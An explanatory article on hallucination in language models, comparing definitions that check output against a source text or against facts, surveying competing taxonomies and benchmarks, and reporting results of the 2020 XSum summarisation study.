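# Hallucination in language models: errors against a source text, errors of fact, and how to tell them apart

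## The two things a model's statement can be checked against

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People usually call a model's output a hallucination when it reads like sound information but isn't. The word covers two different faults. The output may depart from a text the model was given to work from, such as a news article to summarise, or it may be false. The two often occur together, but a summary can follow its article exactly and still be wrong because the article was wrong, and a summary can also add something true that isn't in the article. Checking only against the article, or only against the facts, will therefore miss some of the errors.

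### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. It could pick the most probable token every time, but the more common method is to draw at random from the likely ones. This makes the text more varied but also increases hallucinations, according to *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2025), a survey of research on the subject by Zhang, Li and colleagues. The survey also describes "snowballing", in which an early mistake can lead the model to write later sentences that agree with it, because each chosen token becomes part of the text used in the next computation.

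A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The model represented the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the second line, and when researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead.

The probabilities depend partly on the model's input, which includes the user's request, any accompanying document, and the reply so far. They also depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that were adjusted during training until the model predicted a large collection of text well. Facts that recur in that collection affect the parameters, so a model can finish "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" even if nothing else in the prompt mentions Hungary. Researchers call this stored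 knowledge parametric memory, as in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026).

Sometimes a prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests such conflicts with prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. The study ran 47,299 of these prompts, covering 218 countries, on 31 openly available models. On average the models gave the memorised capital 30 percent of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. The results were sensitive to the prompt's wording. With one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the plain question with a sentence that opens "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim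 shifted all 31 models towards the false answer.

These models are small next to the leading commercial ones (the largest has 32 billion parameters), so the percentages may not carry over. Some of the smallest also look more faithful to the prompt than they are. They repeated a false statement about who wrote a book, but without that statement in the prompt they could not name a single author correctly, so there was no memory for the prompt to override.

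When the prompt and the model's memory conflict, which one the model should follow depends on the task. A model trained before Spain beat the reigning champions, Argentina, in the 2026 men's football World Cup final needs to take the new result from its prompt. If an attacker has planted a false sentence in the prompt, the model should rely on its memory. In both cases, the reply doesn't show the reader where each word came from.

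### Why fluent wording is no sign of support

A reader can judge whether a translation is fluent without seeing the original, but needs both texts to judge whether it is adequate, meaning that it preserves what the original says. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) make this distinction for machine translation (MT) in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They note that a perfectly fluent sentence may have dropped content from the original, reversed a relation, changed a name or added something.

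Fluent wording can hide a translation error. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared neural networks, then new to translation, with the statistical systems that preceded them. In one German test phrase, the rare verb *einkesselte* means that the police closed in on a man. The statistical system did not have the verb and left it in German: "police einkesselte him". The neural system wrote "police stabbed him". The untranslated verb makes the first output worse English, but it also shows the reader where the translation failed.

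Training explains much of this. Summarisation systems of that period learned by raising the probability of each word in a human-written summary. This does not necessarily reward agreement with the article, as Maynez, Narayan and colleagues point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), so a system can still assign a high probability to a sentence that the article contradicts.

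Invented facts arise in a similar way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong and all in the right format. A model can learn the form of a birthday statement from thousands of examples, but a particular person's date follows no pattern.

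Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing generation with an easier task, that of sorting finished statements into valid and invalid. Take a pile in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and sort it by the probability that the model assigns to each. Then:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two corrections

One correction is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it is small after the first stage of training. Spelling has patterns, so valid spellings are easy to tell from errors, and generated text contains few misspellings. Telling true from false is close to guesswork for arbitrary facts, so the model generates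 more errors about them. If a fifth of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors. Developers train models further to decline questions they cannot answer, but this works imperfectly. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, but that a familiar name can override this default even when the model has nothing else stored about the person, and the model then produces a plausible but made-up answer.

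### Two errors and two questions

Zhang and colleagues give a small example of each fault. In one, a user asks for a summary of a few sentences that begin "My friend Hill and I love playing basketball together." The summary reads, "Lucas and I love playing basketball and this makes us good friends." The summary gets the friend's name wrong, and a reader would have to check the user's text, not an encyclopedia, to find the error.

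In the other case, a user supplies no document and asks who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model answers Queen Urraca of Castile, who was his wife. His mother was Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. The prompt contains nothing to check the answer against, so a reader has to consult a history book.

The *source* is the text that the model has to work from. A *claim* is one statement in the output that a reader can check on its own, and a sentence often holds several. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented article about a company with quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary states that the company "exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion". The revenue is right but the comparison is backwards, so the two claims need to be judged separately. A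 claim is *faithful* if the source supports it and *factual* if it is true of the world, and it can be either one without the other.

So there are two questions to ask of any claim: does the source support it, and is it true? Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, have an example in which the answers differ. The source gives Google's founding year as 2001. The company really dates from 1998. Four claims about it fall into four cells:

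| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | "Google was founded before 2005." | "Google was founded in 2001." |
| **The source does not support it** | "Google was founded in 1998." | "Google was founded in 1995." |

The claim at top left does not appear in the source but follows from it, since anything founded in 2001 was founded before 2005. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. The claim at top right is faithful to the source but false, because the source is wrong. "Founded in 1998" is true and would help a user who wanted the right date. Hajji and colleagues still count it as a hallucination, because their definition requires the model to keep to the text it was given even where that text is wrong. That is the right rule for someone who wants to know what a document contains, since a silent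 correction would leave them believing that the document gave the correct date. The last claim, 1995, fails both checks.

Every claim in the bottom row is an *input-conflicting hallucination*, either a contradiction or an unsupported addition. A *contradiction* is a claim that the source rules out, such as "Founded in 1998". The summary about Lucas is also a contradiction if one reads it as naming the friend whom the source calls Hill. An *unsupported addition* is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. It answered "Eihei-ji", which the paragraphs never mention. If a model given the Google source had claimed that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded the company, that would also be an unsupported addition, even though it is true.

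A claim in the right-hand column is a *factual error*, while a true claim that the source doesn't support is a *factual hallucination*, a term from Maynez and colleagues. In their example, a system summarising an article about a London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Other researchers classify these errors differently, and some use the same labels for different things.

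### Omission, ambiguity and bias

A reply can be poor without containing any hallucination. Zhang and colleagues describe one that mentions four steps for changing a flat tyre but explains only two. Both explanations may be correct, and checking the claims one at a time would not reveal the omission. Translation researchers count omissions against a system's adequacy, which makes adequacy a broader notion than faithfulness. A translation that leaves out half of a page can be inadequate even if every claim in it is faithful to the source.

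Ambiguity is a different problem from hallucination. The reply "The capital of a European country" to the question "What is the capital of France?" is true but useless. But removing an ambiguity can create a hallucination. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. A translation that makes the proposal Mohan's adds a claim that the source does not support, unless the surrounding text shows that it was his. Sometimes the grammar of the target language forces a choice, as it often does with gender, and several translations may then be equally compatible with the source.

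Bias can also overlap with hallucination. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a reply that describes a typical elementary school teacher as a woman. The reply is objectionable because it relies on a stereotype, regardless of what the employment statistics show. If the same detail appeared in a summary of an article that never gave the teacher's sex, it would also be unsupported by the source.

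### How the word changed its meaning

"Hallucination" was at first a positive term. In computer vision, around 2000, it meant filling in plausible detail to make a blurry image more useful, according to Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*. The word became negative in machine translation. When Koehn and Knowles gave the German for "Look around you" to a neural system trained on translations of the Koran, it produced "Take heed of your own souls", and they warned that such "hallucinated content" would mislead users. A year later Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

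Summarisation researchers applied the term much more readily. Maynez and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a single span of words that the source didn't support, even if that span was true. As people began asking models questions without supplying a source, the term widened to cover any fluent falsehood. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Maleki and colleagues, who searched publications up to October 2023, found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They collected 333 records that define the term and found no consistent meaning among them. Some of the researchers they reviewed prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication", partly because a language model has no senses to be deceived and partly because the metaphor borrows a symptom of mental illness.

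Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether we use the older or the newer meaning. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on factual question answering might not, because it is true.

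## Deciding what the text must agree with: the competing classifications

Whether the reply about Sherlock Holmes is a hallucination depends on whether we require it to agree with the prompt, the facts about the world, the model's earlier sentences or the text the model learned from. Researchers have built classifications on each of these, and several use the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with different meanings.

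### Two meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations in summaries by where their material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the source article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it. In one of their examples, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith will stand for the Conservatives in the London mayoral election, probably against Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a former mayor of London, which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because the name Nigel isn't in the article.

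Maynez and colleagues meant the labels to help with diagnosis. They suspected that a system with a poor internal representation of the article would make intrinsic errors, and that a system that mostly ignored the article would make extrinsic ones. But where an error comes from is a poor guide to how it relates to the source. "Nigel" contradicts the article, which calls the man Zac, whereas "former mayor" is an unsupported addition.

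*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites the earlier work for its categories but defines them by how the output relates to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither support nor contradict. The two mayoral examples therefore swap labels. In the survey's own examples, an article says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article mentions such trials but not China.

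The source depends on the task. In summarisation it is the article, and in a dialogue it is the conversation so far, together with any background text given to the system. It can also be a database record, as in one of the survey's examples, where the record gives a hotel's name and its moderate price range. A reply that puts the hotel in the high price range contradicts the record, while one that puts it in San Diego adds information that the record doesn't contain. For question answering, Ji and colleagues note that researchers mostly treat world knowledge as the source, so a factual error counts as an intrinsic hallucination.

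The two groups also differ over true additions. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they make a better summary, arguing that human writers also use background knowledge, as when a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues agree that such additions can be informative but report that most researchers treat them with caution, because a reader can't verify them from the source. They report more tolerance in open-ended chat, where a system should also be engaging. Accepting true additions means fact-checking every addition, and most of the additions Maynez and colleagues found were false.

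### Adding the world to the definition

The older labels are awkward when the user asks a question without supplying a document, so Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations into three types. *Input-conflicting* hallucinations depart from the user's instruction or from any text the user supplied to work on. *Context-conflicting* hallucinations contradict something the model wrote earlier. In their example, a reply about the National Basketball Association commissioner first names Adam Silver, who held the post, and later calls him Stern, his predecessor's name. *Fact-conflicting* hallucinations contradict established knowledge about the world or make claims that cannot be verified against it.

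The word "conflicting" is a little misleading. The temple that Llama named in the Steve Jobs example was missing from the source but didn't contradict it, and Zhang and colleagues still call the answer input-conflicting. They also acknowledge a dispute over unverifiable claims. For example, many researchers would not call a model's sensible idea for a research paper a hallucination, even though no reference work confirms it. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination because they want a clear standard that people can apply. This simplifies labelling, but the total then mixes claims known to be false with claims that nobody has been able to check. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) keeps the three types but describes fact-conflicting errors only as false statements that contradict established knowledge.

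Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use two main groups. *Factuality hallucinations* concern the world, and they come in two forms:

- A factual contradiction gets a checkable fact wrong. It may name the wrong entity, as in the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, or the wrong relation, as in the claim that he invented the light bulb, which he improved.
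- A factual fabrication can't be checked against established knowledge. One example is that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The category also includes overclaims, such as the statement that people widely recognise the tower as the start of the global green architecture movement.

*Faithfulness hallucinations* concern the user's input and the reply's consistency with itself. Huang and colleagues give three forms:

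- Context inconsistency is a departure from the supplied text. The text says that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary says that it rises in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency is a contradiction within the reply, such as dividing both sides of 2x = 8 by 2 and getting x = 3.
- Instruction inconsistency is a failure to do what the user asked. A user wants "What is the capital of France?" translated into Spanish, and the model answers that the capital is Paris.

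Calling the last of these a hallucination uses the word very broadly. "The capital of France is Paris" is true, and nothing in the user's text contradicts it. The model did the wrong task, but a person checking the reply claim by claim would find nothing false. The broad grouping is still in use, for instance in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

### The case for leaving factual errors out

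Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject this widening of the term in *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models). *HalluLens* defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with either the user's input or the model's training data, and treats factual error as a separate problem.

Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with questions about the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo in 2021 as the most recent Games. That answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. They do count "Cape Town", because that city has never hosted the Games. In another version, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. Here "Paris" counts as a hallucination because it contradicts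 the document, even though it is true.

Bang and colleagues give two main reasons for separating hallucination from factual error. The first is that judging whether a claim is true requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which one to trust, whereas hallucination is judged against the prompt and the training data, which are fixed texts. The second is that the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it still won't have the location of the 2024 Games, which newer documents could supply. A developer who combined the two problems into one score wouldn't know which remedy had worked.

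Their definition also excludes falsehoods that the model learned, so they do not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. They classify TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, as a test of factuality because a model that repeats a misconception may be reproducing its training data accurately.

Bang and colleagues redefine both "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". For them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or lacks support in it, so the category includes the unsupported additions that Ji and colleagues call extrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. A claim that has no support in either the input or the training data fits both definitions.

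### The same claims under five schemes

The table below applies each set of definitions to five claims. The source for the first four is a sentence adapted from Ji and colleagues' example: the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014. Read literally, the sentence gives the wrong date for the initial outbreak, because the first known Ebola outbreaks were in 1976. The fifth claim is the answer about the Olympics, which a model with the 2023 cutoff and no source text gave after the Paris Games.

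| Claim | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ebola first broke out in 2014." (source supports it; false) | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Fact-conflicting | Factuality | Not a hallucination |
| "The FDA approved the vaccine in 2021." (source contradicts it; false) | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Input- and fact-conflicting | Faithfulness and factuality | Intrinsic |
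| "Merck makes the vaccine." (source silent; true) | Extrinsic, but factual | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness | Intrinsic |
| "Scientists developed the vaccine in Lisbon." (source silent; false) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Input- and fact-conflicting | Faithfulness and factuality | Intrinsic and extrinsic |
| "The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo." (no source; false) | Does not apply | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Fact-conflicting | Factuality | Not a hallucination |

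The three schemes that use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" agree only about the first claim, which none of them counts as a hallucination. Other authors have added to the confusion:

- Huang and colleagues, when they restate the older categories, describe extrinsic output as impossible to verify from the source "or external knowledge bases". The claim about Merck would then not be extrinsic, because anyone can look it up.
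- *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic output as inconsistent with the training data, and also as output that the input can neither support nor refute. One of its examples is a summary that brings up China's testing of a COVID-19 vaccine. The training data of any recent model would support that claim, so the example fits only half of the definition.
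- In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), an intrinsic hallucination arises from "internal inconsistency", which is close to what Zhang and colleagues call context-conflicting.

Readers can't interpret a reported rate of extrinsic hallucination without knowing how the term was defined. "Contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are less ambiguous labels because they describe how a claim relates to the source.

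Some recent work classifies errors without reference to any source. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, separates wrong answers that stay the same when the prompt changes from those that depend on its wording. The distinction may help in choosing a remedy, but someone must first decide which answers are wrong.

### What is lost when Wikipedia stands in for the training data

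HalluLens's definition is hard for outsiders to apply, because the developers of most leading models do not publish their training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. To test short answers, a language model writes a question and a reference answer from a section of a Wikipedia page. A second model compares the tested model's answer with the reference and labels it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinations, since every question is supposed to have an answer.

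Wikipedia is much smaller than a model's training data, so a model may have learned a true detail that appears in a local newspaper but not in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues' definition doesn't count that detail as a hallucination, but their test of longer answers could. The test splits an answer into claims and compares each with the five most similar passages from a selection of Wikipedia pages. A claim can fail because its support is outside Wikipedia or because the search didn't find the right page.

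Training collections also contain falsehoods that Wikipedia does not. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced models' false statements back to collections of training text, which sometimes contained the correct fact, sometimes an incorrect version, and sometimes both or neither. In its example of a collection with both, accurate news articles say that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites say that he was born in Kenya. If a model answers "Kenya", the answer is a hallucination when compared with Wikipedia but not by Bang and colleagues' rule, because some of the model's training data supports it.

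Dates cause a similar problem. The Wikipedia collection used in HalluLens came out in September 2023. If a page changed after a model's training data was gathered, an answer that matches the older version will look like a hallucination. The definition was supposed to exclude cases like this and the Tokyo example.

The tests also include questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. For businesses, events and products, Bang and colleagues ran a web search to make sure the name was unused. A web search is a reasonable way to find out whether the shop exists, but it's only indirect evidence about what the training data contains.

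So in practice the Wikipedia tests come close to measuring factual accuracy, with an encyclopedia as the authority and refusals counted separately. Bang and colleagues found that their short-answer test ranks models in much the same order as SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark that takes about 80 percent of its questions from Wikipedia. Later users of the definition have changed it slightly. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, describe extrinsic hallucinations as claims unsupported by knowledge that the model "is expected to have encountered" in training. This version is easier to defend because judging what a model should have encountered doesn't require access to its training data. Hajji and colleagues expect more. They hold that a model trained on all of Wikipedia should correctly answer any factual question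 about what Wikipedia covers, apart from events after the model's cutoff.

The distinction is still useful to a developer, who can search the training data and choose between adding knowledge and teaching the model to decline. A person judging a reply usually can't tell whether a falsehood was learned or invented, and either kind misinforms the reader. It makes more sense for that person to call the Tokyo answer a factual error and record the date of the question and the model's training cutoff, so that a developer can separate outdated answers from invented ones.

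### A definition that leaves the reference open

Liu and colleagues try to bring these schemes together. They don't choose one reference for every task. Instead, they ask whoever runs a check to specify four things:

- The *reference world*, W = (S, H, R), is what the output must agree with. S is a set of possible states of the world, H is a set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and R is a set of rules for which combinations are allowed. In practice W could be an article, a database or the position on a chessboard.
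- The *view function*, V(W, x), picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input x and available to the model.
- The *conflict policy*, P, determines which source prevails when two disagree.
- The *truth function*, T(x, c), uses W and P to label each claim c as true, false or unknown.

If C(y) is the set of claims that a reader can find in an output y, then:

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

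The Holmes dispute then becomes a disagreement about P, namely whether the prompt or the real world prevails.

Liu and colleagues apply the definition to the earnings summary that reversed the comparison with analysts' expectations. According to the article, TechCorp's chief executive, Jane Smith, also blamed the shortfall on supply chain disruption in Southeast Asia, but in the summary she praised the company's strong performance despite supply chain challenges.

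Here S is the set of facts in the article, H is the instruction to summarise it, and R states that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". The model can see the whole article, and P forbids outside knowledge from overriding it. Liu and colleagues then label three claims:

1. TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion: true.
2. TechCorp exceeded expectations: false, because the article says that it missed them.
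3. Smith praised the company's strong performance: false, because the article has her explaining a shortfall.

The summary counts as a hallucination, since one false claim would be enough. The third label is less secure than the second, though, because it depends on the rule that the article is complete. An executive can explain a shortfall and praise the company in the same interview, and the article doesn't say that Smith offered no praise.

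### When the source is silent

The same rule affects every unsupported addition. Suppose the summary had said that TechCorp has its headquarters in Denver. The article doesn't mention the headquarters, so the natural label is "unknown". The formula counts only "false" as a hallucination, so it would exclude this claim. Summarisation researchers have counted such additions as hallucinations since 2020, so the formula would miss them even though it is meant to include those researchers' definition.

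Treating the article as complete solves this. If it contains every relevant fact, then anything it neither states nor implies is false, including the claim about a Denver headquarters. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. It suits a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but news articles leave out almost everything. Under this assumption, some unsupported claims also count as true. For example, a summary's claim that no TechCorp executive resigned that quarter would pass because the article mentions no resignation, even though the article never says that nobody resigned.

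Liu and colleagues do not assume completeness in every case. In another example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the system retrieves a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The claims about Freedstadt are false. The claim about the population is "unknown", because the document doesn't give a figure. The answer as a whole is still a hallucination, but if it had contained only the invented population, the formula would not have classed it as one.

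A simpler repair is to count "unknown" as a failure whenever the task requires support from the source. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write out this stricter rule alongside a looser one. In their notation, "reference ⊨ c" means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim c, and "reference ⊨ ¬c" means that it contradicts c. An answer fails if it contains at least one claim c for which:

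- under the faithfulness rule, reference ⊭ c, so the reference does not support c;
- under the factual-correctness rule, reference ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is false.

An answer fails both rules if it contains a contradiction or an invented detail. A correct answer that adds something true that isn't in the source fails the faithfulness rule but passes the other.

This difference can change many of the labels in a data set. Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions with short reference answers and collected a reply to each from three small models. A person labelled all 900 replies for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where necessary. The researchers then gave several language models different instructions for labelling the same replies. GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 replies from Mistral-7B as hallucinations with an instruction based on faithfulness, and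 176 with one based on factual correctness. The human annotator labelled 153 of them as hallucinations.

The wording of an instruction can affect a model in many ways, so the researchers also varied its length and structure separately, using GPT-5-mini. Changing the structure alone made no detectable difference, but changing the rule did. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.7, which labelled 163 of the Mistral replies as hallucinations under the faithfulness instruction and 157 under the other. The two models evidently applied the same instruction differently. Instructions for a model used as a judge should therefore state how to treat true information that the reference doesn't mention.

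Neither rule is correct for every purpose. The references here were short answers to trivia and similar questions, not meant as complete accounts of their subjects, so it would be odd to penalise a reply for adding a true date to a correct name. But in a summary of a patient's record, a date that isn't in the record would be a serious fault.

### Objections to a single definition

Liu and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. Some researchers, including Kalai and colleagues, see hallucination mainly as a problem of confidence, in which models guess when they should express uncertainty. Liu and colleagues reply with the example of a program that is using a website and has failed to detect the "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to continue. This avoids a false statement, but the task still fails.

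The reply shows that a program that abstains still lacks the knowledge it needs to answer. But the objectors could be right about hallucination, because under Liu and colleagues' own formula, a program that makes no false claim has not hallucinated.

Liu and colleagues say that retrieving documents helps a great deal because it enlarges what they call the view V. Better access to information does not fully solve the problem, though, because a model can still misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between two of them. Some questions, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, also need reasoning that no document contains.

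The last objection is that a common definition may add nothing, because summarisation, question answering and programs that act on websites already have their own tests and remedies. Liu and colleagues reply that it helps to explain why a remedy works for one task and not another. It would also explain how a model could become more faithful in summaries while becoming less accurate about the world, since the two tests use different references. This is a good argument for stating the reference, but the framework doesn't determine which reference to use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open questions have no single complete reference world, and suggest using a bounded and dated one, such as a particular version of Wikipedia. They also accept that a conflict policy may be subjective when sources disagree.

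The proposal is also inconsistent about the cause of hallucination. It limits hallucination to errors in a model's internal picture of the world, excluding cases where the model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident. Yet its formula counts any false claim in the output, and elsewhere the paper says that a model with an excellent internal picture can still hallucinate through overconfidence. The formula is the more useful part of the proposal because a person who has only the text in front of them can apply it but can't identify the cause.

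### Choosing a reference for three common tasks

A summary should be checked against its source document, even where the checker's own knowledge disagrees with it. A claim passes if it follows from the document and fails if it contradicts the document or adds something unsupported. Labelling these two kinds of failure separately is useful because a reader may tolerate a true addition but never a contradiction. If people will rely on the summary for facts, it also needs a separate check for factual accuracy.

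*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an article about Taylor Swift that misstates the title of her album *1989 (Taylor's Version)* as *1988*. Repeating the error in a summary would be false and correcting it would be unfaithful to the article, but a summary that refers only to "her album" passes both checks. Leaving out a doubtful detail can be the best choice if the reader doesn't need it.

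For an open question with no document, the reference is the world, or in practice a dated source of information about it. The checker needs to decide in advance how to treat claims that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. Zhang and colleagues would count them as hallucinations, but Liu and colleagues would not. Reporting them as a separate group lets readers apply either rule. The check should also cover every claim in the answer. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The description of his novels is accurate, but Jon Fosse won the prize.

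Many chatbots search for documents and then answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The checker then has two references and needs a policy for when they disagree. In the Freedonia example, the user's question places the country on the east coast above New York, but the retrieved document describes it as fictional. Liu and colleagues let the document override both the user's premise and the model's memory. That works when the documents are reliable, but a search can also return an outdated or false page, or several pages that disagree.

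It is therefore best to label each claim in such an answer twice, once for whether the retrieved documents support it and once for whether it is true. If the system retrieves the page about the Olympics on Mars and answers "Mars", the answer matches its source and the search needs fixing. The error is in the model if the search retrieves an accurate page about Paris and the model answers "Cape Town".

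## What summarisation reveals about input-conflicting errors

When a chatbot searches for documents and answers from them, a wrong answer can come from the search, from a misreading or from the model's memory. A bad summary is easier to diagnose because the model is given the whole source in its prompt and the checker can read the same text. An input-conflicting hallucination must therefore have arisen in the summarising.

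Summarising also gives a model many chances to make errors. Older programs were mostly extractive, meaning they copied important sentences from the source. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, note that this method preserves the facts by design but often produces summaries that read badly. Even a copied sentence can mislead if its "she" ends up after a different woman's name. Language models usually write abstractive summaries, which put the content into new sentences. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) attributes the higher risk of hallucination in abstractive summaries to this paraphrasing. To cut 400 words to 20, a model has to merge sentences, find shorter words and drop conditions, and any of these steps can change the meaning.

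### Five hundred BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues carried out the founding study in 2020. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries, and had four systems summarise each one:

- PtGen, a recurrent neural network that can copy words straight from the article.
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network designed for XSum.
- TranS2S, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) that learned only from XSum.
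- BertS2S, a similar transformer that started from BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of general text.

All four models are tiny by current standards, so the results are of historical interest. The study covered 2,500 summaries, including the journalists' own.

Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, with strict instructions to ignore the quality of the writing. They marked every span that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic (a misuse of material in the article) or extrinsic (material from outside it). A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word.

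In a second round, three annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the four systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' summaries were true, so they left them out of this round. Each percentage below is a share of 500 summaries.

| Summaries by | Hallucinated (either kind) | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
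| PtGen | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | 23.1 | not judged |

Even the best system, BertS2S, was faithful in only 26.9 percent of its summaries. Also counting summaries whose additions were true raises that to 34.7 percent. This was the largest gain of any system, probably because pretraining had given BertS2S some knowledge of the world, but only about one in nine of its hallucinated summaries was true. PtGen, which can copy words from the source, had the lowest share of extrinsic hallucinations and the highest share of intrinsic ones. Copying gives a system the right names, but the system can still relate them wrongly.

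The annotators agreed fairly well. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67 to 0.73 for hallucination, depending on the system, and 0.88 to 0.91 for truth.

The counting rules affect these results a good deal. The second round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries, but only about 1,530 count as hallucinated under the unanimous rule. Presumably one or two annotators had marked something in the rest, so a looser rule would have put the rate above 90 percent. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators called it true as a whole, so one with a correct date and an invented name failed. The table therefore doesn't show what share of individual additions were true.

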